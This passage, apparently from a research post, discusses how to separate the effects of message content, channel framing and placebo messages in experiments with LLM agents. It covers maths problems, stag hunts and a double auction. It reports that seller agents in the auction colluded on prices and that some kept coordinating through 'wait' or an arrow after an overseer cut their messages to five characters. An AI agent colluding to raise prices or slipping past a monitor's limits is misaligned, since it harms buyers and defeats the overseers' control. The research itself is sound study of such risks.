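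On a set of competition maths problems, receiving a message about the problem being solved raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no message. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.33 points, so the relevant content accounted for the other 6.67. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 10 points in total, but only 1.88 came from the relevant content, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing only the totals would not have shown how much both models gained from messages about other problems.

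Giving the receiver a message it wrote itself tests whether it needed another agent at all. On the same problems, the 8-billion-parameter model did 10 points better with the other agent's message than with its own (95% interval 2.5 to 20). On easier maths problems, the smaller model did about as well with its own message as with the other agent's. These tests used between 40 and 100 problems, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but they show that a useful message doesn't have to come from another agent.

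Swapping messages between games is harder when agents play repeatedly. A message that thanks a partner for cooperating makes little sense after a defection, so researchers would have to swap messages between games with similar histories. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, swapping words between cooperative rounds would often replace "stag" with "stag", so agents would cooperate about as much with placebo messages as with real ones, even if the word made cooperation possible. Replacing "stag" with a neutral word such as "table" would be a better test, but it might make the sender look unreliable.

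### When subtraction fails

The changes in the invented table add up to the total because each row starts from the one before, but the size of one change can depend on another. Suppose real messages raise the price by $3.00 when the prompt presents the channel as a place to negotiate, but by only $0.50 when no purpose is given. The $3.00 increase then depends on both the messages and the hint about negotiation, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

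The published double auction results include an example of two effects that don't add together, though both come from pressure on the sellers rather than messages between them. A warning that an overseer was monitoring messages lowered the average price by $4.28, from $90.52 to $86.24. An urgent note from the chief executive raised it by $5.74 from the same starting price, to $96.26. If the effects added together, sellers that received both would have averaged $91.98. They averaged $96.16, so the warning made almost no difference when the note was present.

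A placebo's effect can also depend on its label. When *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* replayed Qwen's decisions, attributing a text to the partner made play steadier if the text was a real message but less steady if it was a list of unrelated facts, so no single number describes the label's effect.

Researchers can detect whether the effect of one condition depends on another by testing the conditions in every combination. For example, they could deliver both real and placebo messages under each of two descriptions of the channel. If the difference in outcomes between real and placebo messages changes with the description, they should report the difference for each description instead of one average.

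Smaller steps also need far more data. With ten sessions per condition, the 95% margin of error on the auction's $2.81 price rise was about $3. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, so cutting it to $0.50 would take 36 times as many, or 360 per condition. Replaying single decisions with different messages takes much less computation, but it doesn't show how an action affects later rounds.

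### Agents that will have channels anyway

El Mir and colleagues point out that common frameworks for building groups of agents, such as AutoGen, already rely on messages between agents. One could therefore object that separating the explanations doesn't matter. If deployed agents will have a channel, along with the instructions and drafting that come with it, then buyers and fishers will experience the combined effect of all three.

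This is right when the decision is whether to have the channel at all. A company deciding whether to let its pricing agent write to competitors' agents needs to know how much the whole arrangement would change prices. In the invented example the difference is $4.00, and it doesn't matter that $1.50 of it would remain without relevant messages. The best experiment for this purpose would switch the actual channel on and off, with its actual prompts, and measure prices instead of messages. If the company only wants to know whether buyers are paying too much, it could skip the silent condition and compare prices with the competitive level.

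The combined effect is a poor predictor of how well a remedy will work if it leaves part of the arrangement in place. In the invented market, a filter that replaced every message with harmless text would lower the price by $2.50, not the full $4.00. If most of the rise had come from announcing the channel, the filter would have done little, and rewriting the prompt would have been a better remedy.

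The overseer in the double auction used two remedies together, which makes it hard to choose between them based on the result. It threatened sellers with the loss of their trading licences and, once it found serious collusion, limited their messages to five characters. Some sellers still tried to coordinate by sending "wait" or a downward arrow. The average price under oversight was $86.24, slightly below the $87.71 that sellers got without any messages. This suggests the threat may have mattered as well as the message limit, but the experiment can't show whether either would have worked alone.

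The combined effect is also a poor basis for predicting what will happen with a different channel. A deployed agent will rarely have the same prompt, partners and message limits as the agents in an experiment. If the effect came from the content of messages, it should shrink on a channel that carries only order numbers and delivery dates, but it might not if it came from the mere mention of a channel.
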